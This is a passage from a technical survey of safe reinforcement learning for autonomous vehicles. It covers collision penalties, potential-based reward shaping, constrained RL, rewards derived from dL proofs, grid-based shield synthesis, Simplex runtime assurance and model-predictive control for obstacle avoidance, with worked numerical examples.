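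Increasing the collision penalty to make a controller safer can stop the vehicle from moving at all. Suppose arrival earns 1, a collision earns −P and ends the drive, and a parked car earns 0. A policy that collides on a fraction p of its drives then earns (1 − p) − pP on average, which is positive only if p is below 1/(1 + P). With the penalty of 0.75 that Cornelisse and colleagues used, driving earns more than parking even for a policy that crashes on 57 per cent of its drives. With a penalty of 200, driving earns more only if the policy crashes on fewer than 1 in 201 drives. Raising the threshold to a million kilometres between collisions, on drives of 10 km, would take a penalty of about 100,000. An untrained policy crashes on most drives, so under such a penalty it earns most by staying parked, and it then learns nothing about driving.

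Cornelisse and colleagues write that if penalties are much more likely than goal rewards during training, the estimated returns can become too pessimistic, and learning then makes actions such as strong acceleration less probable.

Some developers therefore penalise standing still as well. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward for highway driving that subtracts 100 if the car collides or if it is almost stationary after the first ten seconds. Otherwise, the car earns about one point per metre. This keeps it moving, but if something blocks the whole road, the car earns nearly the same undiscounted total whether it stops just short of the obstacle or hits it.

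Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves. The penalty can also depend on the severity of the crash. Sisask and colleagues subtract C(1 + 0.1v) for a collision at v metres per second, where C is at most 1. For the car on the downhill road, the penalty would be up to 1.26 for hitting the obstacle at 2.6 m/s and up to 1.96 at 9.6 m/s. Unlike the safety formula in the dL proof, this penalty grows with the speed of impact. But it grows too slowly to reflect the difference in severity, since the faster impact has nearly 14 times the energy.

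### Penalties for coming close

A collision penalty is zero whenever the vehicle misses the obstacle, whether by a millimetre or a metre, so many rewards also include a measure of closeness. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the time gap to the vehicle ahead, the time to collision and the distance to the nearest object.

*Hybrid DQN-TD3 Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small robot 100 points for reaching its goal and subtracts 100 for a collision. At every other step, the reward is half the robot's forward speed minus half its turning rate. It drops by a further (1 − x)/2 if the nearest obstacle is x metres away and x is below 1. This discourages closeness, but a robot that drives straight at 1 m/s, 0.4 m from a wall, still receives a positive reward of 0.5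 − 0.3 = 0.2 per step.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) measured the effect of adding a distance penalty to the reward. A simulated robot arm had to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. It trained with pillars 30 mm in radius and was then tested with pillars of up to 55 mm. The penalty began 80 mm from a pillar's surface and grew with the square of the arm's intrusion into that zone.

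| Reward in training | Clearance, 30 mm pillars | Safe arrivals, 30 mm pillars | Safe arrivals, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2, plus distance penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Without the distance penalty, the arm cut close to the pillars because each step reduced its reward. Even a fiftyfold increase in the collision penalty produced a useful margin in only a few of the ten training runs. The distance penalty produced one in all thirty runs, but made paths about 19 per cent longer. However, the arm kept the same distance from the pillars' centres whatever their width, so wider pillars used up the margin.

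Each term added to the reward can also have loopholes. In the simulator of Sisask and colleagues, a red light is a line across the lane that enters the intersection, and crossing it reduces the reward. Some cars drove round the end of the line through the oncoming lane. They accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

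Reward shaping adds rewards to guide the learner towards good behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how this can go wrong with the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. If every step in the right direction also earns 3, a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can earn more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

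Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a potential Φ(s) to every state, and a move from s to s′ earns the additional reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

On the bicycle, a step forward now earns an additional 3 and a step back loses 3, so a loop gains nothing. The general proof is short:

1. Let Q(s, a) be the best expected return after action a in state s, under the original reward R. It satisfies Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)], where the maximum is over the next action a′.
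2. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation.
3. The result is Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].
4. This is the same equation for the shaped reward R + F, so the best expected return under that reward is Q(s, a) − Φ(s).
5. Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so the best action in every state stays the same.

Potential-based shaping therefore adds no safety of its own in obstacle avoidance. Suppose Φ is −1 within a metre of an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 1, the vehicle loses 1 when it enters this zone and gains 1 when it leaves, so if the risky overtaking manoeuvre has a return of 0.5 under the original reward, it still has a return of 0.5 after shaping. Hao's distance penalty, by contrast, lowers the arm's reward at every step near a pillar without returning it later, so it changes which policy is best.

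The theorem requires Φ to be zero at the end of every drive, including drives that end in a crash. If the developers forget to set it to zero, the shaping becomes an extra collision penalty.

Potential-based shaping can change the speed of learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect as starting a learner with the potential Φ as its initial estimate of the returns. A good potential may therefore prevent some crashes during training, and may lead to a better policy if training stops early.

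### Letting the penalty adjust itself

Constrained reinforcement learning spares developers the choice of a penalty. They define a cost, for example 1 for each collision, and a limit d on its expected total. The task is then to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return of policy π and J_C its expected cost. A common method introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 and alternates between two steps. The learner improves the policy under the combined score J_R − λ(J_C − d), and the algorithm then updates the multiplier:

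λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), with a step size η.

The multiplier λ is a collision penalty that rises while the policy crashes more often than the constraint allows and falls when it crashes less often. Hao mentions two refinements. Constrained policy optimisation bounds the expected cost during the search for a policy, and PID Lagrangian methods stabilise the updates of λ.

In the overtaking example, suppose there is no discounting and the limit is one collision per thousand drives, so d = 0.001. The manoeuvre raises the penalised return only when λ is below 200. The multiplier therefore settles near 200, and the policy can overtake on one drive in five, because 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.001. The average risk meets the limit exactly, but the risk is 0.5 per cent on drives with the manoeuvre, five times the limit, and zero on the others. The constraint would also hold if all the risk fell on one dangerous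 bend.

The learner also has to crash before the multiplier λ rises. With η = 1,000 and a policy that always overtakes, λ grows by 1,000 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 4 per update, so it takes 50 updates to reach 200. The method therefore suits a simulator better than a road. A cost built from a learned safe set, like that of Jiang and colleagues, can signal danger before the crash.

### Rewards taken from a proof

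Both the penalties and the costs so far come from a developer's judgement. Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, derive them from a proved dL model instead. A ModelPlex monitor answers only true or false. Qian and Mitsch turn it into a number that measures how clearly an action passes or fails:

- A condition θ ≥ 0 or θ > 0 takes the value θ.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.
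- An equation θ = 0 takes the value −|θ| if it is false. If it is true, it drops out of any "and" that contains it, since its value of zero would otherwise hide the other conditions.

They prove that a positive result means the monitor is satisfied and a negative one means it is violated. Their model concerns speed limits, and a stationary obstacle amounts to a speed limit of zero. For the car in the running example, their formula gives the familiar threshold of 17.35 m at 10 m/s. Leaving out the conditions on speed, the monitor is

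(−5 ≤ a⁺ ≤ 2 ∧ d > 17.35) ∨ (a⁺ = −5 ∧ d ≤ 17.35).

The left half covers free choice of acceleration far from the obstacle, and the right half covers full braking close to it.

| Distance (m) | Chosen acceleration (m/s²) | Value of "free choice" | Value of "full braking" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2 | −5 | 2 |
| 15 | 2 | −2.35 | −7 | −2.35 |
| 12 | 2 | −5.35 | −7 | −5.35 |
| 12 | −3 | −5.35 | −2 | −2 |
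| 12 | −5 | −5.35 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 5 | 2 | −12.35 | −7 | −7 |

The learner now learns how wrong a forbidden action is. At 12 m, braking at 3 m/s² is wrong, but less wrong than accelerating. The last row shows a weakness that Qian and Mitsch acknowledge, which is that the calculation compares metres with metres per second squared. The penalty for accelerating never exceeds 7, however close the car is to the obstacle.

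The basic version gives the car its ordinary reward and adds the monitor's result only when that result is negative, meaning the car has violated the monitor. It ignores positive results because they could teach the car to be overcautious. But if accelerating at 15 m earns 3 points, a penalty of 2.35 does not deter the car from doing so. Scaling functions are therefore added, which may change the size of the result but not its sign. One function cubes negative results, so −2.35 becomes about −13, but this weakens small violations, with −0.5 becoming −0.125. For speeding, another function takes the cube root of violations smaller than 1 and cubes larger ones, so −0.5 becomes −0.79. Other functions reward the car for staying just inside the limit, or at a chosen distance from it.

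Qian and Mitsch tested these rewards in a simulator where a car drives on a road with speed limits of 50, 80, 40 and again 50 km/h. With the basic version, training converged after about 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for a hand-written reward, although the two used different learning rates. Some of the policies obeyed every limit, but others were speeding where the limit dropped.

In a second set-up, the researchers deliberately gave the car an odd goal: to reach each speed limit by the end of its zone. The basic and potential-based versions did not violate the monitor. With the scaled version, the car entered the 40 km/h zone at about 80 km/h. At its maximum braking of 3 m/s², it would need about 62 m to slow to 40 km/h. Adding a potential does not change which policy is optimal, so a safer optimal policy cannot explain why the potential-based version had no violations.

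The reward is derived from a proof, but the policy trained on it is not proven safe. Justified Speculative Control blocks actions that violate the monitor, whereas here a violation only lowers the reward. Qian and Mitsch themselves recommend adding a dL-based shield to deal with the remaining violations.

### How good reward-trained drivers have become

A policy can still drive very well. The best evidence comes from Gigaflow, the self-play system that Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues report an average of 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. Their policy, trained without human driving data, also beat earlier systems on three benchmarks.

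The networks that Sisask and colleagues trained had lower overall scores than Gigaflow, but one came close to it in avoiding vehicles and pedestrians. That network collided with vehicles 15 times across three benchmarks. In three of those collisions another car hit it from behind, in one an oncoming car strayed into its lane, and in one the cars were already touching when the scene began.

An expected return is also an average over the traffic in the simulator, and other traffic may behave differently. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies against copies of themselves for 100 billion steps. The policies almost never caused a collision when driving among such copies, but they caused about ten times as many among cars that followed a simple rule-based model. More training did not close the gap, and a more elaborate reward, with terms for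 comfort and lane-keeping, widened it. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow with narrowing the gap by varying the reward from driver to driver, so that each policy meets many driving styles.

### Evasion at the limits of grip

Emergencies are the best argument for leaving the policy unrestricted. A car at 20 m/s with 7 m/s² of grip needs about 29 m to stop. If it uses all that grip to steer, it moves 2 m sideways within about 15 m, ignoring the time it takes to start turning. When the obstacle is between about 15 and 29 m away, only a swerve can prevent the crash, so a proof that covers only braking gives no guarantee.

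Planning such a swerve requires a good model of the tyres. A simplified model may treat the sideways force as proportional to the angle at which the tyre slips. The force from a real tyre reaches a maximum, so a planner with this model overestimates the available grip at the limit. A more accurate model takes longer to solve. A learned policy can do its slow computation in training, in a simulator with realistic friction, and then respond almost at once.

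Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a collision-avoidance policy by racing it among 15 other cars. The policy was a small PPO network that received 170 distance readings and controlled throttle and steering. It earned 5T² per step, where T is the throttle between 0 and 1, and lost 2 points for flipping the steering from one extreme to the other, which worked only in the simulator.

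The reward included no collision penalty, but a crash ended the run and with it all future reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, full throttle forever earns 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 points, so a fast car loses up to 500 points by crashing. A car at half throttle loses up to 125. The implicit penalty therefore shrinks when the car can expect little future reward, as in an emergency.

The researchers trained one policy to overtake in the direction of traffic and another to drive against it. They transferred both policies to a one-tenth-scale car without further training, and the car had to avoid another car at an intersection. The baseline was model-predictive control (MPC) with a simplified linear vehicle model, a ten-step horizon and a repulsive field around obstacles. They ran each method ten times per scenario at 1 m/s.

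| Method | Avoided, car from the right | Avoided, head-on | Avoided, car from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Policy trained with the traffic | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Policy trained against the traffic | 80% | 60% | 70% |

In each side-on scenario, the policies' results differed by one trial. The head-on gap of six successes to one is more convincing, though chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 17. The better policy still crashed in four of ten head-on trials.

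Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the head-on gap to computing time, because the network takes 0.2 milliseconds and the baseline takes 13.2. But at 1 m/s the car travels only 1.3 cm in 13.2 milliseconds, so the simplified model or the short horizon seems a more likely cause. The test probably did not reach the limits of the tyres' grip. An ordinary car's turning radius of about 5 m scales down to 0.5 m, and at 1 m/s such a turn needs 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration, less than a third of what tyres usually provide on a dry road. The experiment therefore supports the transfer from racing to avoidance better than it supports the argument about tyres. The slippery-road drive by Jiang and colleagues is a closer test of that argument.

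A learned swerving policy can be used alongside a monitor that certifies only braking. Once the car is too close to an obstacle to stop, the monitor has no safe action left to enforce, so a policy that takes over only in those states cannot weaken the proven guarantee.

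## What does a shield built from a finite abstraction guarantee?

With a collision penalty, the learner can still choose an unsafe action. A dL monitor blocks unsafe actions, but someone has to find the invariant first. Shield synthesis automates that step. A program takes a safety requirement and a finite model of the vehicle, and computes which actions are safe in each state. The result is exact for the finite model, but a real vehicle moves continuously, so the guarantee depends on how the model represents that motion.

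### From a requirement to a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard method. Developers write the requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators for time, such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". For the car in the running example, the requirement is simply G(d ≥ 0). A formula can also span several steps. In one example, a valve fills a water tank and must keep each new setting for three seconds. Half of that rule is

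G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

The method accepts only requirements whose violation shows up after finitely many steps, so it cannot enforce "the car eventually arrives". It can enforce a requirement such as "if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds".

The program then builds the shield:

1. It translates the requirement into an automaton, a finite machine that follows events step by step and enters an error state when they violate the requirement.
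2. It combines this with a second automaton, the abstraction, in which the developers have described everything the environment might do that matters for safety.
3. It treats the result as a game. The environment chooses what happens next, the controller chooses actions, and the controller loses if the play reaches the error state.
4. It computes the winning region, which contains the states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
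5. In each state, it permits exactly those actions that are certain to lead back into the winning region.

The tank's game has 602 states. The tank can hold 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in, and there may be no outflow. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield enforces the requirement if the abstraction is correct, and that it forbids an action only if a violation could follow under the abstraction. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action, much as Justified Speculative Control does after a mismatch.

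### Solving the game for a braking car

Suppose the car from the running example can only brake fully or hold its speed. Each decision to brake lowers its speed by 2.5 m/s, so a car that starts at 10 m/s has five possible speeds. We can divide the road into 1.25 m cells, numbered from the obstacle, so that cell 0 covers distances from 0 to 1.25 m.

Braking from 10 to 7.5 m/s moves the car forward 4.375 m, or 3.5 cells. The model records only which cell the car is in, so the car may end up three or four cells closer, and the environment chooses which. Braking from 7.5, 5 and 2.5 m/s brings it at most three, two and one cells closer, respectively.

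The program first assumes that every state without a collision is winning. In each round, it removes the states in which every action might lead to a collision or to a state it has already removed. The table shows the nearest cell that is still winning.

| Speed (m/s) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7.5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
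| 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

At 10 m/s, the first round removes cells 0 to 3, because braking may bring the car four cells closer. In the second round, the car must also reach cell 3 or higher at 7.5 m/s, so it must start in cell 7 or higher. A fifth round removes no more states, so the remaining states form the winning region.

A car at 10 m/s must therefore be in cell 10 or higher. Holding that speed brings it exactly four cells closer, so the shield permits this only from cell 14 (17.5 m) upward. The program found these limits without using the formula v²/2B.

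### What the cells cost

The shield treats a car at 10 m/s as lost when it is 12 m from the obstacle, although it could stop in 10 m. The cause is rounding, which assumes the worst position within the cell at each of the four braking steps. The loss depends on the size of the cells:

| Cell length (m) | Distance the shield requires at 10 m/s (m) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 15 |
| 1.25 | 12.5 |
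| 0.625 | 10 |

The last value is exact only because each braking step happens to cover a whole number of these short cells. Samari and colleagues call an abstraction sound if a controller that is safe in the abstraction is safe in reality, and complete if the reverse also holds. The grid here is sound but generally not complete. Shorter cells reduce the loss, but halving the cell length in each of four dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 16.

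A missing transition is more dangerous than a coarse cell. Suppose the program finds transitions by simulating the car only from the centre of each cell. Braking from 10 m/s then appears to bring the car exactly three cells closer every time, and the program misses the transition that brings it four cells closer. The same iteration now accepts a car at 10 m/s in cell 6, and lets it hold that speed in cell 10. A car 12.5 m from the obstacle may therefore continue at 10 m/s for half a second. It is then 7.5 m away and hits the obstacle at 5 m/s despite full braking.

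### Shields from simulation

Researchers still use simulation because no algorithm can determine the exact transitions for every hybrid system. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), the program places a grid of points in each cell, with n evenly spaced points along each dimension. It simulates the system from each point for one decision period and records the cell where the system ends up. With k variables, this takes nᵏ simulations for each cell and action. The paper acknowledges that this method cannot give hard guarantees.

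In the main test problem, a controller must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. JuliaReach, a tool that computes reachable sets with guaranteed bounds, took 41 hours to produce a shield that was safe by construction. Sampling with n = 4 on the same grid of 3.6 million cells took 19 minutes. On a coarser grid, the shield made with n = 2 let the ball stop in at least one test run, while the one made with n = 4 had no failures in a million runs.

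In the cruise-control problem, a car has to follow as closely as possible behind another that may brake or accelerate freely. With 190,000 cells, the program classified even the starting state as unsafe. With 1.5 million cells, it found a shield in 13 to 36 minutes, depending on the number of samples. Brorholt and colleagues then let a driver choose at random among the actions the shield permitted. The car never crashed, which gives 99 per cent confidence that at least 99.9995 per cent of such runs are safe.

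They chose a random driver because a trained one might avoid danger on its own and test the shield less. But a trained driver rewarded for following closely may spend more time at the edge of the winning region, where a missing transition does the most harm. The bound of five crashes per million runs applies only to the random driver in the simulator, so a trained driver needs its own test.

Passing every test also does not show that the program found all the transitions. For a voltage converter on a coarse grid, sampling with n = 2 produced a shield that passed every test. With n = 3 and n = 4, the program found more transitions and classified the starting state as unsafe. The first shield probably worked because the coarse cells made it conservative enough to offset the missing transitions.

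Samples can support a proof if we know a limit on how far apart nearby starting points can end up. Samari and colleagues distinguish these guarantees, which rely on Lipschitz continuity, from statistical ones. In the braking example, two cars that start half a cell apart also end half a cell apart, so adding half a cell on each side of the simulated end point restores the missing transition. Jumps make such limits harder to find because one of two neighbouring states may jump while the other does not.

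### Reducing the number of cells

Brorholt's group at Aalborg University has since tried to make the grids smaller. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) begins with the example of a point that circles an obstacle and never touches it. On a coarse square grid, rounding makes the point appear to drift inwards, and the program marks every cell unsafe. In polar coordinates the radius stays constant, so the apparent drift disappears.

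For a simulated satellite that had to avoid several round obstacles, the same change of coordinates cut the grid from 176,400 to 27,300 cells and the computing time from 161 to 10 seconds. The satellite earned 1.50 points with the new shield and 0.79 with the old one, which had blocked safe space around the central obstacle. For the bouncing ball, using energy instead of height cut the grid from 520,000 to 650 cells. Both changes rely on a quantity that the motion conserves, so a person again has to supply the kind of insight that a dL proof requires.

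In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024), each car in a column gets a separate shield that uses only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Without further assumptions, no such shield exists, because a car cannot prevent the one behind from hitting it and leaving it out of control. Each shield therefore assumes that the shield of the car behind prevents this. Computing separate shields took seconds instead of hours, and the cars don't have to communicate. The guarantee fails if an unshielded car joins the column.

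*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates the sampling method and merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions. The tool reduced a shield for the bouncing ball from 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions, making the shield easier to store on a vehicle's computer. A controller trained behind this shield kept the ball bouncing in all 10,000 test runs.

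*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents the group's most recent shield, which allows some risk. The program is given the possible transitions and estimates their probabilities while the agent learns. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a "robust" shield blocks the action and an "optimistic" one permits it. The robust shield may prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show the action is acceptable. This method recomputes the shield, whereas Feng and colleagues adapt the bounds in a proved formula.

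If the grid stores only positions, a shield needs memory to enforce requirements on acceleration or jerk, because calculating speed takes two successive positions and calculating acceleration takes three. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, prove that a requirement on the k-th derivative can require the shield to remember k positions. They solve the simpler requirements first and discard the losing states before adding the next requirement. For a simulated vehicle near a wall on a 540 by 120 grid, this took 24 seconds, while solving for all the requirements at once exceeded the one-minute limit. When they raised the vehicle's top forward speed from 12 to 16 cells per step, both methods exceeded the limit.

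All the car games so far assume that the shield knows the car's true cell. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) points out that when the controller cannot observe the full state, it may need to remember earlier observations just to stay safe. Developers have to include any sensor errors in the game, as they do in a dL model.

### Shielding during training or only afterwards

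A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the learner has chosen it. Developers can also activate it from the start of training or only once training is over. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two times in the cruise-control problem, where a lower cost means better driving:

| Use of the shield | Average cost |
|---|---|
| After training, random choice among permitted actions | 11,371 |
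| After training, choice optimised for low cost | 10,768 |
| During and after training | 6,912 |

A driver trained without the shield learns to rely on actions that the shield will later block. Optimising the replacement actions recovers only a small part of the difference. The table covers a single problem, but the learners trained with a shield also did better in the other case studies.

Alshiekh and colleagues found that a shield could also speed up learning. They trained a DQN to steer a simulated car around a block. The shield's only information was which walls were within 60 pixels of the car, and computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

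### Does the learner come to depend on the shield?

A learner that never experiences the result of a bad action may not learn to avoid it. If the shield replaces "accelerate" with "brake" and the learner credits the resulting reward to "accelerate", the two actions look equally good. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the learned policy may then include forbidden actions. Alternatively, they suggest punishing the learner for choosing such actions, but this does not guarantee that it will stop. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. Removing it can be dangerous, as Wang's motorway agents showed when they drove without their barrier filter.

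Because the shield is part of the controller, it is reasonable to judge the policy only with the shield in place, as long as the shield works. But if the program missed a transition or the camera misses an obstacle, the policy has to keep the vehicle safe by itself, in just the situations that the shield kept it from encountering.

Punishing the learner for each correction reduces the dependence, as it did in Wang's tests, but it can also worsen performance. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, only a learner that was not punished for corrections found the best path. That learner submitted three actions in order of preference, and the shield carried out the first safe one.

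Training without a shield and adding it later preserves any caution the learner has acquired, but the cruise-control results show how poorly this can perform. It also requires a simulator, since the learner has to crash to learn. The shield must be on from the start when training on a real vehicle.

### When control returns to the learner

The Simplex architecture combines an untrusted controller, such as a learned policy, with a simpler trusted one and a switch that chooses between them. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) explains why it is unsafe for the switch to simulate the untrusted controller for a short time and let it continue if the simulation contains no collision. Suppose the running example's car is 12 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and the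 learner wants to accelerate. A half-second simulation ends 6.75 m before the obstacle, so the switch allows it. The car is then moving at 11 m/s and needs 12.1 m to stop, so braking can no longer prevent a collision.

A safe switch uses a recoverable set, an invariant safe set that the vehicle never leaves under the trusted controller. At every decision, the switch lets the learner act only if the learner's next step would end inside this set. The same rule determines when the learner regains control.

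If the trusted controller always brakes fully, the recoverable set contains the states with d ≥ v²/2B. At 17 m and 10 m/s, accelerating would require 17.35 m, so the learner may not accelerate and the car brakes. Half a second later, the car is 12.6 m away at 7.5 m/s. Accelerating now requires only 11.2 m, so the learner regains control. To avoid frequent handovers, developers can require an extra margin before returning control to the learner, which is again hysteresis.

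The recoverable set depends on one backup, whereas a shield accounts for every sequence of actions in its model. If the backup only brakes, the set excludes states from which the car could recover only by swerving. Miller and colleagues also show that the rule may stop a learner that would have returned to safety by itself. Model-predictive shielding simulates the backup at each step to check whether it could still recover.

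Miller and colleagues train the switch itself by reinforcement learning. In their main experiments, it earns 1 point whenever the untrusted controller acts and pays a penalty for entering an unsafe state. They prove that in a deterministic model with n states, a penalty of

r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

is large enough to make the best policy safe, provided a safe policy exists. Here r_max is the largest reward for one step. In practice they replace n with the length of a run. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485 points.

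The theorem concerns the best policy, and a trained network may fall short of it. In simulations with cars and aircraft, the trained switch caused no collisions, while some of the lookahead rules did. The trained switch also often used the untrusted controller over 50 per cent more than the lookahead rules did. However, a rule based on reachable sets used the untrusted controller more than the trained switch did in two kinds of scenario.

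### A computed shield and a proved monitor

Both a shield and a ModelPlex monitor filter a learner's actions, but they obtain their lists of safe actions differently:

| | Monitor from a dL proof | Shield from a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Work for people | Write the model, find the invariant, guide the proof | Write the model, choose the cells |
| Work for the computer | Check the proof and derive the monitor | Find the winning region |
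| States covered | All that satisfy the invariant | Winning cells of a bounded grid |
| Times covered | Every moment | Usually only the decision times |
| Vehicle parameters | Symbols | Fixed numbers |

If the car's brakes weaken from 5 to 4.2 m/s², developers can update the monitor by changing one number, but they must solve the game again to update the shield. The shield's guarantee also depends on which times it checks. A car at 10 m/s travels 5 m between decisions, so a shield that checks only the car's position at those moments could let it drive through a barrier 1 m thick. Modellers can prevent this by making a crash permanent in the model, as in the column of cars, where a collision leaves both cars in a "damaged" state.

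A shield built from a sound abstraction gives an absolute guarantee for its model, as a dL proof does, while one built from samples gives a statistical guarantee. The sampling method needs only a simulator, so it can handle random bounces and complicated equations for which nobody has found an invariant. The shield also permits every action that is safe in its finite model, whereas a monitor permits only the actions included in the proof.

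The number of grid cells limits the shield, just as it limits Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A dL proof has no grid, but the arithmetic left to check can be just as difficult. Brorholt and colleagues note that deciding these arithmetic formulas may take doubly exponential time, and that the problem becomes undecidable when the formulas include trigonometric functions, which a turning car's equations normally contain.

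## How does model-predictive control avoid obstacles, and when does it fail?

Model-predictive control (MPC) computes actions while the vehicle is moving, and only for its current state, whereas a grid-based shield is computed in advance for every state on the grid, which may take hours. Several times a second, MPC uses a model to plan the next few seconds, carries out the first action of the plan and starts again. This suits roads on which new obstacles keep appearing. But each plan covers only a short time, and the computer has to finish each one before the next action is due.

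### The optimisation problem

Let x_0 be the measured state and u_0, …, u_{N−1} the next N actions. At every decision, the computer solves this problem:

minimise ℓ(x_0, u_0) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + g(x_N)
subject to
x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) (the model),
u_k ∈ U (the limits of steering, engine and brakes),
‖p_k − c‖ ≥ r (the obstacle),
x_N ∈ X_f (the terminal set).

The cost ℓ may penalise hard steering or driving slower than desired, and g scores the last state of the plan. Here p_k is the vehicle's planned position, c is the obstacle's centre, and r is the minimum distance to keep between them. The vehicle carries out only u_0, measures its new state and solves the problem again. Each plan starts from the present, so its end moves forward with the vehicle. Engineers call this a receding horizon.

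*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for city traffic that looks 3 seconds ahead in 30 steps and replans ten times a second. Each time, it solves an optimisation problem with 304 variables and 818 constraints. The limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard, but the obstacle constraint is soft, so a plan may violate it for a very large penalty. The problem therefore still has a solution when the car cannot keep its distance. In tests, the planner loosened the collision constraint on about 2.5 per cent of steps.

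### Left or right as an integer variable

The obstacle constraint makes the problem non-convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If an obstacle covers the sideways positions from −0.5 to 0.5, a car can pass at 1 or at −1, but the average of those two paths goes through the obstacle.

In a convex problem, a plan that no small change can improve is the best plan overall. In a non-convex problem, a solver that improves a first guess step by step normally stays on the side of the obstacle where the guess began, even if the other side is much better, and it may get stuck between the two sides. In *Temporal Cascading of Planning and Control for Quadrotor MPC* (2025), a simulated drone got stuck in front of cube-shaped obstacles. Enclosing the cubes in spheres let the drone get past, but at a large distance. When the planner progressively smoothed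 the cubes' shapes instead, the drone could fly close to them without getting stuck.

Another option is to make the choice of side explicit, with a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1. With a large number M, such as 100, the planner requires the following while the car is alongside the obstacle:

y_k ≥ 0.5 − M(1 − δ)
y_k ≤ −0.5 + Mδ

The first line applies only when δ = 1 and requires the car to pass on the left, while the second applies only when δ = 0 and requires it to pass on the right. For a fixed δ, each line describes a convex region, so if the vehicle model is linear and the cost quadratic, the problem becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program, for which reliable solvers exist. In *Solving Hybrid Model Predictive Control Problems via a Mixed-Integer Approach*, Nodozi and Sanfelice convert problems to the same form when the model itself jumps between modes.

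With n obstacles there are 2ⁿ combinations of sides to pass on, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 obstacles. Solvers can discard most of them without trying them, but *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) points out that the problem is NP-hard and that the worst-case time of any exact method grows faster than any polynomial. The time can still be manageable in practice, as with the quadrotor planner, which needed less than a second with 50 obstacles. *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that many systems also split the work between a slower planner, which picks the side, and a fast continuous controller, which works out the motion.

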